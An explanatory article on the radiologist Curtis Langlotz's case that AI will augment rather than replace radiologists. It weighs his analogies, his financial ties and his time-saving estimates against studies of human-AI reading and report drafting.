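# Curtis Langlotz on AI hype and the future of radiology: interviews and talks

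## Who is Curtis Langlotz, and which prediction are they answering?

Curtis Langlotz is a radiologist and computer scientist at Stanford University who has studied artificial intelligence since the early 1980s. Langlotz directs the university's Center for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine and Imaging (AIMI) and was president of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) in 2024. Since at least 2017, Langlotz has argued in talks, interviews and articles that AI will change what radiologists do without putting them out of work.

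Langlotz's argument began as a reply to Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks. In 2016 Hinton said that deep learning, the neural-network method behind most current AI, would outdo radiologists within five years and that medicine should stop training them.

### What a radiologist does

A radiologist is a doctor who specialises in medical images: X-rays, mammograms (X-rays of the breast), ultrasound, and the stacks of cross-sections that CT and MRI scanners produce. Before a scan, the radiologist looks at why another doctor ordered it and chooses a protocol, which sets how the machine should take the pictures. Afterwards, the radiologist examines the images, compares them with the patient's earlier scans and writes a report for the doctor who ordered them. If a finding is urgent, the radiologist phones that doctor. Other doctors also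 call to ask what a result means or which test to order next.

Radiologists spend most of their day on images. Langlotz (2025), in *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, averaged two observational studies that timed radiologists at work. Performing and interpreting imaging exams took 66.7% of their time, and choosing protocols took 5.5%. Talking to technologists, nurses, fellow radiologists and referring doctors took about 11%, and talking to patients 0.2%. The data are thin, since one study followed 14 radiologists in three Canadian hospitals and the other looked at a neuroradiology fellow in one academic hospital. Jeff Chang, co-founder of the reporting-software company Rad AI, gives a higher figure in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), saying that reporting took 75 to 80% of the day before AI tools arrived. His company sells software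 to reduce that time, but either figure helps explain why a forecast about reading images sounded like a forecast about the whole profession.

The argument over jobs is about whether AI will replace radiologists or augment their work. Replacement means AI doing a radiologist's job, so that hospitals need fewer radiologists or none. Augmentation means AI taking over or improving parts of the job while a radiologist remains responsible for the result. AI products come in several types, which affect a radiologist's day very differently.

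| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Detection tool | Software that marks areas of an image that may be abnormal, for a radiologist to confirm or reject | A marker on a possible lung nodule |
| Triage tool | Software that moves probably urgent studies to the front of the reading queue | A head scan with a suspected bleed jumps the queue |
| Report drafting | AI writes a first version of the report, which the radiologist edits and signs | A draft report on a chest X-ray |
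| Study delegation | AI clears studies that are almost certainly normal, and no radiologist reads them | A clear screening mammogram |
| Opportunistic screening | AI looks for disease in a scan that a doctor ordered for another reason | Calcium in the heart's arteries on an ordinary chest CT |

Study delegation takes the radiologist out of the reading. The other tools normally keep a human in the loop, meaning a person reviews the AI's output before it affects a patient. Generalization matters for all of these tools. It is how well a model performs at hospitals and on patients unlike those in its training data.

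### Career

Langlotz grew up in St. Paul, Minnesota, and took every degree at Stanford. *Curtis Langlotz*, a biography from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, lists a degree in human biology, a master's in computer science, an MD and a PhD in medical information science. Langlotz took a first AI class in the early 1980s while reading *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter's book on minds and formal systems, and told Thomas (2024), in *Clinical translation of machine learning for medical imaging*, that "everything clicked". Langlotz recalled that AI's effect on medicine was very abstract and distant at the time.

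Much of Langlotz's research since has dealt with text as well as images. Langlotz led the development of RadLex, a standard vocabulary for radiology, along with a set of standard exam codes and a library of report templates, and wrote a book on how to write radiology reports. That work probably helps explain why Langlotz told Thomas that drafting reports is a favourite use of AI. As a resident, Langlotz did some of their earliest research on whether hospitals could justify the cost of digital image archives, and now finds it funny that anyone needed to ask.

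AIMI started in 2018. It supported more than 150 faculty members in early 2024 and more than 250 by late 2025, according to Langlotz in Stanford University's *Academic institutions are where most of the progress will be made* (2025). Its first public dataset, CheXpert, contained hundreds of thousands of anonymised chest X-rays licensed for noncommercial use. By late 2025 AIMI had released more than 20 datasets, including CheXpert. It has also begun to license data or technology commercially.

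Langlotz has also used this technology outside the laboratory. In 2024 Langlotz was still reading chest X-rays two shifts a week and helping to set the information technology strategy for Stanford's radiology practice. According to RSNA's *Building Intelligent Connections*, Langlotz joined the society's board in 2016, chaired it in 2023 and was the society's president in 2024, and has founded three health care technology companies. The speech-recognition company Nuance bought the most recent of them, Montage Healthcare Solutions, in 2016.

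### Financial interests

Langlotz has disclosed financial ties to the industry whose effects these talks and articles assess. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Replace Radiologists?*, an editorial making the case against replacement, Langlotz (2019) reported a consulting fee from the AI company Whiterabbit.ai and stock options in Whiterabbit.ai, Nines.ai, GalileoCDS and Bunkerhill. Langlotz also reported AI research contracts from the scanner makers GE, Philips and Siemens.

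The list has grown a good deal since. *Reference-Guided Data Curation for 3D Medical Vision-Language Pretraining* (Patsatzi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a November paper that Langlotz co-authored, lists equity in ten companies. Langlotz sits on the boards of two of them, Sirona Medical and Bunkerhill Health. The other eight are Abxtract, ADRA.ai, Galileo CDS, Harrison.ai, Radiology Partners, Raidium, TurboRadiology and Whiterabbit.ai. Langlotz has also received consulting fees from Sixth Street, Everlight Radiology and Gilmartin Capital, and lecture fees from Philips Medical, Canon Medical, McKinsey and Singapore's health ministry, and has patents pending with GE HealthCare. Stanford has received licensing fees from Harrison.ai and grants or gifts from 21 organisations, including Google Cloud, Microsoft and Siemens Healthineers. *CheXthought* (2026), an April paper that Langlotz also co-authored,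 lists all the same equity stakes except Raidium.

None of this shows that Langlotz is wrong, and the disclosures give no amounts, so the stakes could be trivial or large. But his best-known line, that radiologists who use AI will replace those who don't, suits a company that sells AI to radiologists, which needs them to keep their jobs and buy its software. The line also suits a radiology society. Radiology Partners, which runs radiology practices, has a slightly different interest, because it gains if each radiologist can get through more work.

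Langlotz's research and financial interests overlap directly in at least one case. In the 2025 workforce paper, Langlotz cites Abxtract's website as an example of software that summarises a patient's medical record, and by April 2026 Langlotz held equity in Abxtract. The paper assumes that such software saves only a little time, so the overlap can't explain its overall result.

Langlotz also criticizes the industry at times. In July 2026, Langlotz told Imaging Technology News that detection and triage tools can slow radiologists down, because somebody has to sort the true alarms from the false ones. Langlotz owns shares in AI companies, so this criticism deserves more weight than the praise does.

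### The 2016 prediction

There are several versions of Hinton's remark, and the physician Robert Wachter gives one of the fuller ones in *Premature Autopsy*. In it, Hinton compares radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but not yet looked down. He says it is "completely obvious" that deep learning will do better than radiologists within five years. He also says that training should stop now, and that anyway "we've got plenty of radiologists already."

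Sources quote the prediction with different deadlines. The New York Times gave five years in a feature that the Malaysian newspaper The Star reprinted as *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025). Fortune (2026) gives five years, or ten at most. The five-year deadline passed in 2021, and the ten-year deadline falls in 2026.

The economist Joshua Gans, who was present when Hinton spoke, separates the remark into a prediction about technology, that AI will perform the diagnostic task without a human, and advice about the labour market, that medicine should stop training radiologists. Gans thinks Hinton was qualified to make the prediction, but the advice depends on many things outside a computer scientist's expertise. It could be terrible advice even if software matched radiologists at finding a given abnormality on a given type of scan. This distinction is useful for reading Langlotz,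 whose replies are mostly about the job.

Hinton was not alone. In the 2019 editorial Langlotz dates the peak of the hype to 2016 and lists three other forecasts from that year:

- Ziad Obermeyer and Ezekiel Emanuel wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that machine learning would "displace much of the work" of radiologists and anatomical pathologists, the doctors who examine tissue.
- Richard and Daniel Susskind argued in the *Harvard Business Review* that machines would replace many professionals, doctors included, because most professional work breaks down into routine tasks that need no judgment, creativity or empathy.
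- Andrew Ng, the Stanford computer scientist who founded the Google Brain project, told *The Economist* that AI would replace radiologists sooner than their executive assistants.

Obermeyer and Emanuel were predicting what would happen to the work, while Ng and Hinton were predicting what would happen to the people who do it. The two can differ, because a profession can lose much of its present work and stay the same size if enough new work arrives. Langlotz's editorial treats all four as making one forecast, as most of the later commentary has, and sums up the mood: "Scientists crowed; radiologists cowered; ventures capitalized." The forecasts continued after 2016. The workforce paper includes one from June 2019, a month after the editorial came out, in which the investor Vinod Khosla said, in effect, that radiologists still practising in ten years would be causing deaths.

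Radiologists took all this seriously. According to the editorial, medical students hesitated to enter the specialty and many radiologists checked their retirement accounts. Shadpour Demehri, a radiologist at Johns Hopkins, recalls the anxiety of 2015 and 2016 in a CNN story that appears as GRASP Lab's *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026). Langlotz says the fear peaked later, around 2019.

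Hinton has since partly retreated from his prediction. According to *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, he told the New York Times in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expects a combination of AI and a radiologist to interpret most medical images, with radiologists becoming much more efficient and more accurate.

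Hinton's clarification fits his prediction better than his advice, since a person thinking purely about image analysis has no obvious reason to say that there are plenty of radiologists already. Still, his revised forecast is close to Langlotz's own. In a 2025 Washington Post interview, quoted in Stanford DBDS's *Curt Langlotz in Washington Post*, Langlotz said that "a human plus a machine is better than either one alone." They now disagree mostly about the long run. Hinton still thinks he was right about the direction, while Langlotz thinks human and machine intelligence are different in kind and will go on complementing each other.

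### Where Langlotz has made the case

In his early appearances, Langlotz rebuts the prediction that AI will replace radiologists. From about 2024, he spends less time on that question and more on which AI tools are worth having.

- 27 November 2017: a session at the RSNA meeting in Chicago. According to Stanford AIMI's *RSNA 2017*, Langlotz read out Hinton's coyote remark and a string of gloomy headlines, then asked how many in the room would fly in a plane with no human pilot.
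- 15 May 2019: the editorial in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*, an RSNA journal, which puts the arguments of the 2017 talk in writing.
- 15 November 2021: Stanford Medcast's *Episode 28* (2021), a podcast for practising clinicians, on the state of AI research and how health systems could prepare for new tools.
- 2023: an editorial with ten predictions about AI in radiology, and an RSNA podcast on the same theme. The first prediction is that radiology will keep leading the rest of medicine in AI.
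- February 2024: a keynote at a medical imaging conference of SPIE, the optics society. In the interview beforehand, Langlotz told Thomas that health care had not yet had its "ChatGPT moment", when a model trained on a huge dataset turns out to be good at tasks nobody expected.
- Late 2024: the President's Address at the RSNA meeting, on connections between people and with technology.
- 2025: the Washington Post interview, and in November the Stanford profile, where Langlotz predicts that universities will make most of the progress in medical AI. In December came the workforce paper, with a first numerical estimate of the radiologist time that AI could save.
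- 4 March 2026: a keynote, "The Future of AI in Medical Imaging", at the Precision Medicine World Conference in Silicon Valley. The PMWC programme also has Langlotz in a public conversation with Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. In an undated written interview for the same conference, Langlotz, in *Curtis P. Langlotz's responses to interview questions from Tal Behar*, stood by the line about radiologists who use AI and went further, predicting that these technologies would displace no radiologist at all.
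- 16 July 2026: the trade-press interview on efficiency, in which Langlotz compares report drafting to the software that writes up a doctor's notes during a clinic visit. The doctor no longer starts from a blank page.

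## Why does Langlotz say AI will not replace radiologists?

At the 2017 RSNA meeting, Langlotz asked whether AI would ever replace radiologists. Stanford AIMI reported that he answered no, but that "radiologists who use AI will replace radiologists who don't." The 2019 editorial ends with the same line.

Langlotz's line that radiologists who use AI will replace those who don't is about competition between radiologists, and it doesn't address how many of them hospitals will need. Suppose a hospital has ten radiologists and AI lets each one do 25% more work. If the number of scans stays the same, eight radiologists can read them all, and the two who lose their jobs may well be the ones who never learned the software. The line would still be true even though the department had shrunk by a fifth, so Langlotz's claim that AI will not replace radiologists depends on his other arguments.

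### The autopilot

Langlotz followed his question about flying without a pilot by comparing pilots with radiologists. Both do high-risk perceptual work, taking in a lot of data before deciding what to do. Pilots happily leave the monotonous parts to the autopilot, but if a sensor fails, a trained pilot can look out of the window and overrule the system. In the editorial, Langlotz described the radiologist's equivalent of an autopilot as software that finds lung nodules and breast calcifications, tracks liver tumours from scan to scan and measures organs.

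This describes who does what fairly well, but it predicts the number of jobs less well. Airliners used to carry a flight engineer as well as two pilots, until automation eliminated the engineer's job. Airliners still have human pilots, but airlines employ fewer people in each cockpit.

The comparison also works only if the human can still fly unaided. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes a 2025 Polish study of doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, their detection rates for precancerous growths dropped from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop, and it covered colonoscopy rather than radiology.

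Some radiologists have the same worry, though. Xiao Wenbo, who heads radiology at the First Affiliated Hospital of Zhejiang University, says junior radiologists can write nearly senior-level reports with AI but fall back to junior level without it. She proposes that the doctor read the scan first and the AI check it afterwards. Her comments appear in 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026), a Chinese news feature whose title begins "Hinton was wrong".

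### MRI

Langlotz expects deep learning to follow the same course as MRI, which people also once thought would make radiologists unnecessary. They believed the pictures were so clear that the result would be obvious and a family doctor could take it from there. In practice, somebody had to set up the machine for each medical question and tell real findings from artifacts, the false patterns that the scanner itself creates. Radiologists learned the physics, and residency programmes began to teach it. In a video interview with AuntMinnie, Langlotz described AI as the next wave after CT, MRI and ultrasound.

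The history of MRI is a fair warning against assuming that an impressive machine will replace radiologists. But MRI scanners produce images for a person to interpret, so each new scanner gave radiologists more to read, whereas AI does some of the interpreting. MRI is therefore a poor precedent for what happens when a machine does radiologists' main task, though it is a good one for their ability to master new technology.

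### Bank tellers

Langlotz also showed the 2017 audience a graph of cash machines and bank tellers increasing together. According to the editorial, the United States had 60,000 cash machines and 485,000 tellers in 1985, and 352,000 machines and 527,000 tellers in 2002. Langlotz added an official count of 600,500 tellers for 2008 and a projection of 638,000 for 2018. On this account, tellers had moved from handling deposits and withdrawals to more interesting work.

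The projection was badly wrong. Archived Bureau of Labor Statistics figures show 560,000 tellers in 2010, and a later table shows 502,700 in 2016, three years before the editorial came out. The agency's current figures are in *Tellers*, last updated in August 2026.

| Year | US bank tellers |
|---|---|
| 1985 | 485,000 |
| 2002 | 527,000 |
| 2008 | 600,500 |
| 2010 | 560,000 |
| 2016 | 502,700 |
| 2025 | 339,200 |
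| 2035 (projected) | 294,500 |

The US now has 30% fewer bank tellers than in 1985. The older and newer figures may not come from exactly the same count, but the fall is far too big for that to matter. Even the Bureau of Labor Statistics underestimated the decline when it projected 460,900 tellers for 2026. In its table *Occupations with the largest job declines*, it projects that only seven occupations will lose more jobs than tellers by 2035.

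The bureau attributes the growth in teller numbers to banks opening branches, where most tellers work. Then online banking and mobile cheque deposits gave customers fewer reasons to visit, and the number of branches fell. Video kiosks now let one teller serve customers at several branches.

The comparison with bank tellers supports Langlotz's argument for about twenty years, then counts against it. Cash machines took over part of the job while demand for the rest was growing, but later technology removed much of the demand for tellers altogether. Radiology's equivalent of new bank branches is the growing number of scans, which could protect jobs for a long time. Still, the later drop in demand for tellers makes the comparison less reassuring than it may have seemed in 2019.

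### Rare diseases

Langlotz's best technical argument was that radiologists recognize a much broader range of diseases than AI. A catalogue of radiology diagnoses lists nearly 20,000 terms for disorders and imaging observations, with more than 50,000 causal links between them. In 2019, AI could find one disease or a handful. Radiologists also learn to spot uncommon ones, such as sickle cell disease or the lymphomas that can follow an organ transplant. AI was good at finding common diseases but "a long way from recognizing zebras," a medical term for rare diagnoses.

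That was a fair point about how people built medical AI at the time. DAMO Academy, an Alibaba research lab, made separate CT models for cancers of the pancreas, stomach, bowel and oesophagus. Each new disease took two or three years of finding and labelling cases, then training and testing a model. Zhang Jianpeng, who worked on the bowel cancer model, told 新智元 that at this speed the work might take more than a lifetime.

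In September 2026 the lab and Xiao's hospital published DAMO RADAR in *Science*. The single model checks a contrast-enhanced abdominal CT for 146 conditions. It learns from existing hospital reports by matching each organ to the sentences about it, so doctors don't have to label thousands of images by hand. Its average AUC was 0.913 in internal testing and about 0.895 at eight other centres. (AUC measures how well a test ranks sick patients above healthy ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) In a comparison with 26 radiologists from 14 hospitals, RADAR had a higher average accuracy than 23 of them.

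Other models have also become broader. *One AI Model, 750 Tasks* (2026) describes Merlin, a Stanford CT model that can do about 750 tasks after training on 15,000 scans, though a task is not the same as a disease. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (Hollon, 2026) presents Neuro-VL, a brain imaging model trained on nearly a million imaging studies. It diagnosed, located and described abnormalities better than general-purpose models did, and misleading clinical assumptions affected it less often.

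All of this still falls short of 20,000 terms, but general-purpose models challenge Langlotz's argument more directly, because nobody has to build them one disease at a time. The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India tests them on Radiology's Last Exam, or RadLE, a set of deliberately difficult cases. In September 2025, expert radiologists got 83% of its 50 cases right, trainees got 45%, and the best model, GPT-5, got 30%. Two months later, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that Google's new model scored 51% through its web interface, and 57% averaged over three runs with more thinking time.

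The lab's second version has 200 cases and compares 16 models with a panel of radiologists. The best model was almost as accurate as the radiologists, according to The Decoder. The main score also accounts for confidence. A confident right answer earns full points, a confident wrong answer loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. On that measure, the radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Many models gave wrong diagnoses with complete confidence.

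Rare diseases therefore protect radiologists much less than they did in 2019. On these tests, radiologists still have a better sense of when they might be wrong. That matters a great deal to patients, but it's a narrower advantage, and AI companies are working to reduce it. Meta nearly halved the hallucination rate of its Muse Spark 1.1 model, mainly because the model now declines to answer more often.

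The editorial's remark about artificial general intelligence has held up worst. Langlotz called the notion of such a system "destined to replace us" as fanciful as giving human qualities to submarines. His sentence includes the word "today", and no general-purpose model of 2019 could do much with a CT scan. But he used the point to dismiss the question of replacement, and that argument held for only a few years. General-purpose models now come close to expert radiologists' accuracy on hard cases, so the idea is no longer fanciful, though people can argue about whether to call these models general intelligence.

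### Human plus machine

Langlotz's most durable claim is that a human and machine together do better than either alone. In 2025 quotes that Stanford DBDS reproduced, he said this had been true since the 1980s.

Langlotz argues that radiologists do better with AI than without it, and that radiologists with AI do better than AI alone. Only the second claim is an argument against replacement, because if AI did better alone, adding a radiologist would make the diagnosis worse.

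*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested both claims across 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, in medicine and many other fields. It measured differences in Hedges' g, the gap between two groups in standard deviations. People with AI did clearly better than people without it (g = 0.64), but the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.23).

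The average combines two opposite effects, and the difference matters a lot for radiology. People and AI together beat either alone when people were better at the task (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one experiment, the AI spotted fake hotel reviews 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. With the same setup and bird photographs, the AI again got 73%, but people got 81% and the two together reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI.

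This would explain why Langlotz's claim seemed true for so long. For most of the time since the 1980s, radiologists were better than the software, which is when teamwork helps. It also means the claim should get weaker as the software improves. But the experiments included students and online workers as well as doctors, so they are only indirect evidence about radiologists.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) ran a much more direct test in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They cite Langlotz's editorial as arguing that AI should assist radiologists rather than replace them, and thank him among the radiologists who helped with the project. They had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 Stanford patients under four conditions: with or without AI predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI predictions were based only on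 the X-ray. Five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai supplied the reference diagnoses.

The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Showing them its predictions moved their answers about 18% closer to the AI's but didn't make them more accurate on average. AI help improved their readings when the AI predicted with high confidence that there was no abnormality, but made them worse when its prediction was uncertain or when the radiologists were already confident that nothing was there. Access to the clinical history cut their average error by 4%, so Langlotz is right that radiologists have useful information that the AI lacks.

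The trouble is in how they combine the two. Agarwal and colleagues describe it with a formula for the odds that a radiologist gives to an abnormality:

log(reported odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

The strength of the AI's evidence is how much more likely its prediction would be if the abnormality were present than if it were absent. An ideal reasoner gives both terms their full weight (b and d both equal 1) and allows for any overlap between them. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, with b smaller than d. They also treated its prediction as independent evidence even though they and the AI were looking at the same X-ray, so they could count a suspicious shadow twice.

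These results also raise doubts about the MRI argument that radiologists learn a new machine's weaknesses. All the participants had read about the model's performance, studied 50 examples of its output and passed a comprehension test, and about 60% had used radiology AI before, yet they still misjudged the model. Years of practice might teach radiologists more than an afternoon of training. The experiment also used an academic model from 2019, and its main results cover only two broad kinds of chest abnormality.

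Some good evidence supports Langlotz's view. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that an ideal combination of radiologist and AI would reach an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 written case descriptions. Groups that mixed people and AI models were more accurate than doctors or AI alone, because people and machines make different mistakes that partly cancel out. But the study pooled separate answers about written cases, which is different from a radiologist looking at a scan with the AI's opinion already on the screen.

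The biggest real-world test is MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to ordinary or AI-supported screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reports the final results. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, software scored the images for risk, sent each one to one or two radiologists, and marked suspicious areas. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the ordinary group, with the same rate of false alarms. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were slightly rarer with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, against 1.76), but that difference could be due to chance.

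MASAI is strong evidence that radiologists do better with AI than without it. But it had no group in which AI read the mammograms alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists added anything to the AI. The radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. That is welcome where breast radiologists are scarce, and it also means that the better results came with much less radiologist time per patient.

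RADAR's reading test also doesn't compare radiologists using the model with the model alone. With RADAR's help, radiologists' sensitivity rose by 10% and their reading time fell by 30.7% compared with unaided radiologists. The comparison with RADAR alone would be more interesting, because the model had already beaten most of the group on its own.

### The critics

*Artificial Intelligence May Cause a Significant Disruption to the Radiology Workforce*, by Maciej Mazurowski of Duke University, examines six of the profession's usual reassurances. Three are that AI will never match radiologists, that radiologists do more than interpret images, and that they will spend the time saved on reading with patients and other doctors. The others concern regulators, legal liability and patients' trust. Mazurowski finds some merit in several, but concludes that even together they don't rule out serious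 disruption. The evidence since then has mostly supported this modest conclusion. Even if radiologists do many things besides reading scans, hospitals may not want to pay as many people to do them.

Pranav Rajpurkar, a Harvard AI researcher and one of Agarwal's co-authors, argues from the experiment that giving every radiologist an AI assistant is the wrong design if radiologists combine their own judgment badly with the AI's. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that most cases should go either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone. Rajpurkar and the cardiologist Eric Topol have publicly argued for dividing the work this way. Radiologists would still have jobs under this plan, but AI would handle some patients without them, replacing them for that part of the work. Better training could change the result, since the same calculation assigns many more cases to radiologists with AI if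 they learn to weigh the AI's predictions correctly.

Langlotz came closest to replying in July 2026, when Imaging Technology News asked about autonomous AI. Langlotz said "a lot of work remains" on how radiologists and AI should work together, and repeated that the combination beats either one alone and that radiologists should always stay in the loop. Langlotz would give machines routine tasks such as measurements, while humans would work out the disease process, interpret the findings, think about treatment and talk to the clinical team.

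That differs from having a radiologist second-guess the AI's diagnosis, and it may work better. Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend giving the human and the AI the parts of a task that each does best. Only three of their 106 experiments set such a division in advance. In those three, the combination did slightly better on average than either the human or the AI alone (g = 0.22), but with so few experiments the difference could easily be due to chance.

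## How much radiologist time does Langlotz expect AI to save?

Most radiology AI is for detection, and Langlotz doesn't expect these tools to save much time, given their false alarms. In an interview that Medical Brief carried, he praised AI for moving urgent head scans to the top of the list. That gets some patients an answer sooner, but the radiologist still has just as many scans to read.

Langlotz is much keener on report drafting, and told Imaging Technology News in July 2026 that it saves "quite a bit of time and cognitive effort". Langlotz said that as radiologists become more efficient, "there will be a lower need for radiologists' time", which will help them cope with the growing number of scans. Langlotz therefore expects each scan to need less work, so the claim that nobody loses a job depends on the number of scans growing fast enough to use up the time saved. Langlotz quantified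 the saving in the single-author workforce paper of December 2025.

### How the model works

Langlotz starts with the share of the day that radiologists spend on each task. He divides the 66.7% spent performing and interpreting exams among X-rays, CT and other scans, based on the number of each that Americans have every year, the number that radiologists read, and the work each scan takes. He then gives a low and a high estimate of the percentage effect each AI application will have on each task five years ahead.

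Finally, Langlotz multiplies the effects. If better ordering software prevents 3% of scans, report drafting can only save time on the other 97%. He estimates that radiologists would work 33% fewer hours in five years' time for the same amount of imaging, with a range of 14% to 49%.

| AI application | What changes | Base case | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study delegation, mammograms | Scans that need a radiologist | −50% | −30% to −60% | Published studies |
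| Study delegation, X-rays | Scans that need a radiologist | −40% | −30% to −50% | Published studies |
| Study delegation, other scans | Scans that need a radiologist | −3% | −1% to −5% | Judgment |
| Report drafting | Reading time | −20% | −10% to −30% | One X-ray study, plus judgment |
| Detection tools, X-rays | Reading time | −5% | 0 to −15% | Weak evidence |
| Detection tools, other scans | Reading time | 0 | −5% to +5% | Judgment |
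| Triage tools | Reading time | −1% | 0 to −5% | Little evidence |
| Ranked lists of possible diagnoses | Reading time | −1% | 0 to −5% | Judgment |
| Summaries of the patient's record | Reading time | −2% | 0 to −4% | Judgment |
| Opportunistic screening, CT and X-rays | Reading time | +2% | 0 to +5% | Judgment |
| Advice to doctors ordering scans | Number of scans, except X-rays and mammograms | −3% | 0 to −6% | Mixed evidence |
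| Automatic choice of protocol | Time choosing protocols | −60% | −30% to −70% | One study |

Langlotz also assumes that AI will cut the time spent on several kinds of communication by 30%, again without published evidence of time saved. He says that many of the estimates come from personal experience because nobody has reliable measurements.

The assumptions about study delegation and report drafting matter most. For delegation, Langlotz's base case uses the highest figures in the studies he cites, which suggest that AI could clear up to 50% of screening mammograms and up to 40% of outpatient X-rays. He applies those rates to all mammograms and all X-rays, including those of hospital inpatients, who are presumably more likely to have something wrong with them. He says the estimates allow for such differences, but it's hard to see how, since they equal the published maximums.

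The 66.7% is uncertain too, because it includes procedures as well as reading. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* cites a 2012 study of three hospitals, apparently one of the two that Langlotz averaged, in which direct image interpretation took 36% of radiologists' time. If that share were typical and AI didn't speed up procedures, it would save roughly 21% of hours under the same assumptions. Langlotz tested a higher share, with interpretation at 80% of the day, and got a saving of 35%.

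### X-rays and CT scans

For X-rays, delegation leaves 60% of the images for a radiologist and drafting cuts the time on those to 80%. The remaining factors are detection tools, record summaries, triage tools, ranked diagnoses and opportunistic screening:

0.60 × 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 1.02 ≈ 0.45

Radiologists would therefore spend 45% as much time reading X-rays as they do now. For CT, the first two factors are ordering advice and delegation, and detection tools make no difference:

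0.97 × 0.97 × 0.80 × 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 1.02 ≈ 0.74

Delegation accounts for almost the whole gap between the X-ray and CT savings. Without it, the X-ray saving would also be about 26%. The CT saving depends on report drafting, and without drafts it falls from 26% to 8%.

If radiologists still read every scan, the same method gives a total saving of roughly 23%. Reading time falls by about a quarter for every type of scan, and the savings on protocols and communication are smaller. Nearly a third of Langlotz's 33% therefore comes from letting AI clear scans alone, which is hard to reconcile with his view that a human should always stay in the loop.

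### Time savings in practice

The evidence for report drafting comes from Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital system. In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025) compared 11,980 X-rays that radiologists had reported with an AI draft with the same number that those radiologists had reported earlier without one. The average reporting time fell by 15.5%, from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds. The margin of error on that 29.4-second saving was 21.5 seconds, so the true reduction could plausibly be as low as 4% or as high as 27%.

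Reviewers who didn't know which reports had started as drafts found no difference in accuracy. Radiologists without access to the drafts got no faster over the same period, which makes it more likely that the drafts caused the saving. But the study wasn't randomised, and only 12 radiologists read the chest X-rays and only 15 read the other X-rays.

Langlotz raised the figure to 20% for all scans, because drafts should help more with CT and MRI. That is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. In *AI-Assisted Brain Tumor MRI Reporting and Treatment-Planning Segmentation*, a neuroradiologist with 25 years of experience reported 30 MRI cases 35% faster with AI.

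Other X-ray studies give a wide spread of results:

- Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, tested drafts on 296 patients in three Chinese hospitals. Junior radiologists took 18.3% less time, and experts rated their reports slightly higher.
- In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, three radiologists wrote 50 reports with and without suggested text. They were 7.8% faster with it, which could be chance.
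- Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, had eight Singapore radiologists report 1,054 chest X-rays. With AI, the median time fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds, or 73%.

The Singapore result is far above Langlotz's upper limit of 30%, but the study's design probably inflated it. The radiologists had read the same X-rays at least four weeks earlier, and the researchers required them to use the tool.

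Sridharan and colleagues' results also show a problem with multiplying the effects. The drafts cut reporting time by 90% on normal X-rays but by only 36% on critical ones. If AI had cleared most of the normal X-rays, radiologists would be left with the ones on which drafts help least. Normal X-rays are also quicker to read. In a study of 18,680 chest X-rays described in *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, radiologists without AI averaged 13.1 seconds on the X-rays the AI considered normal and 14.8 seconds overall. At that speed, delegating 40% of X-rays saves about 35% of the reading time.

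Detection tools have a more mixed record. *Measuring the Impact of AI on Report-Drafting Efficiency in Chest Computed Tomography* (2026) covers 185,044 CT scans at two Beijing hospitals that introduced software for finding lung nodules. The researchers compared the change in reporting time for chest scans with the change for other CT scans, which the software didn't affect. Overall, reports took 0.86 minutes longer with AI. At Tsinghua Changgung Hospital the increase was 0.90 minutes, which could be chance. At Beijing Anzhen Hospital, radiologists saved time in the first year and more in the second, when reports took about 28% less time than before the hospital introduced the software.

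That supports Langlotz's warning about detection tools, at least for the first year. It also suggests he may be too pessimistic about the longer run, since the model caps the saving from detection tools on CT at 5%. One hospital isn't enough to settle the question, and the researchers timed only the junior radiologists who drafted each report.

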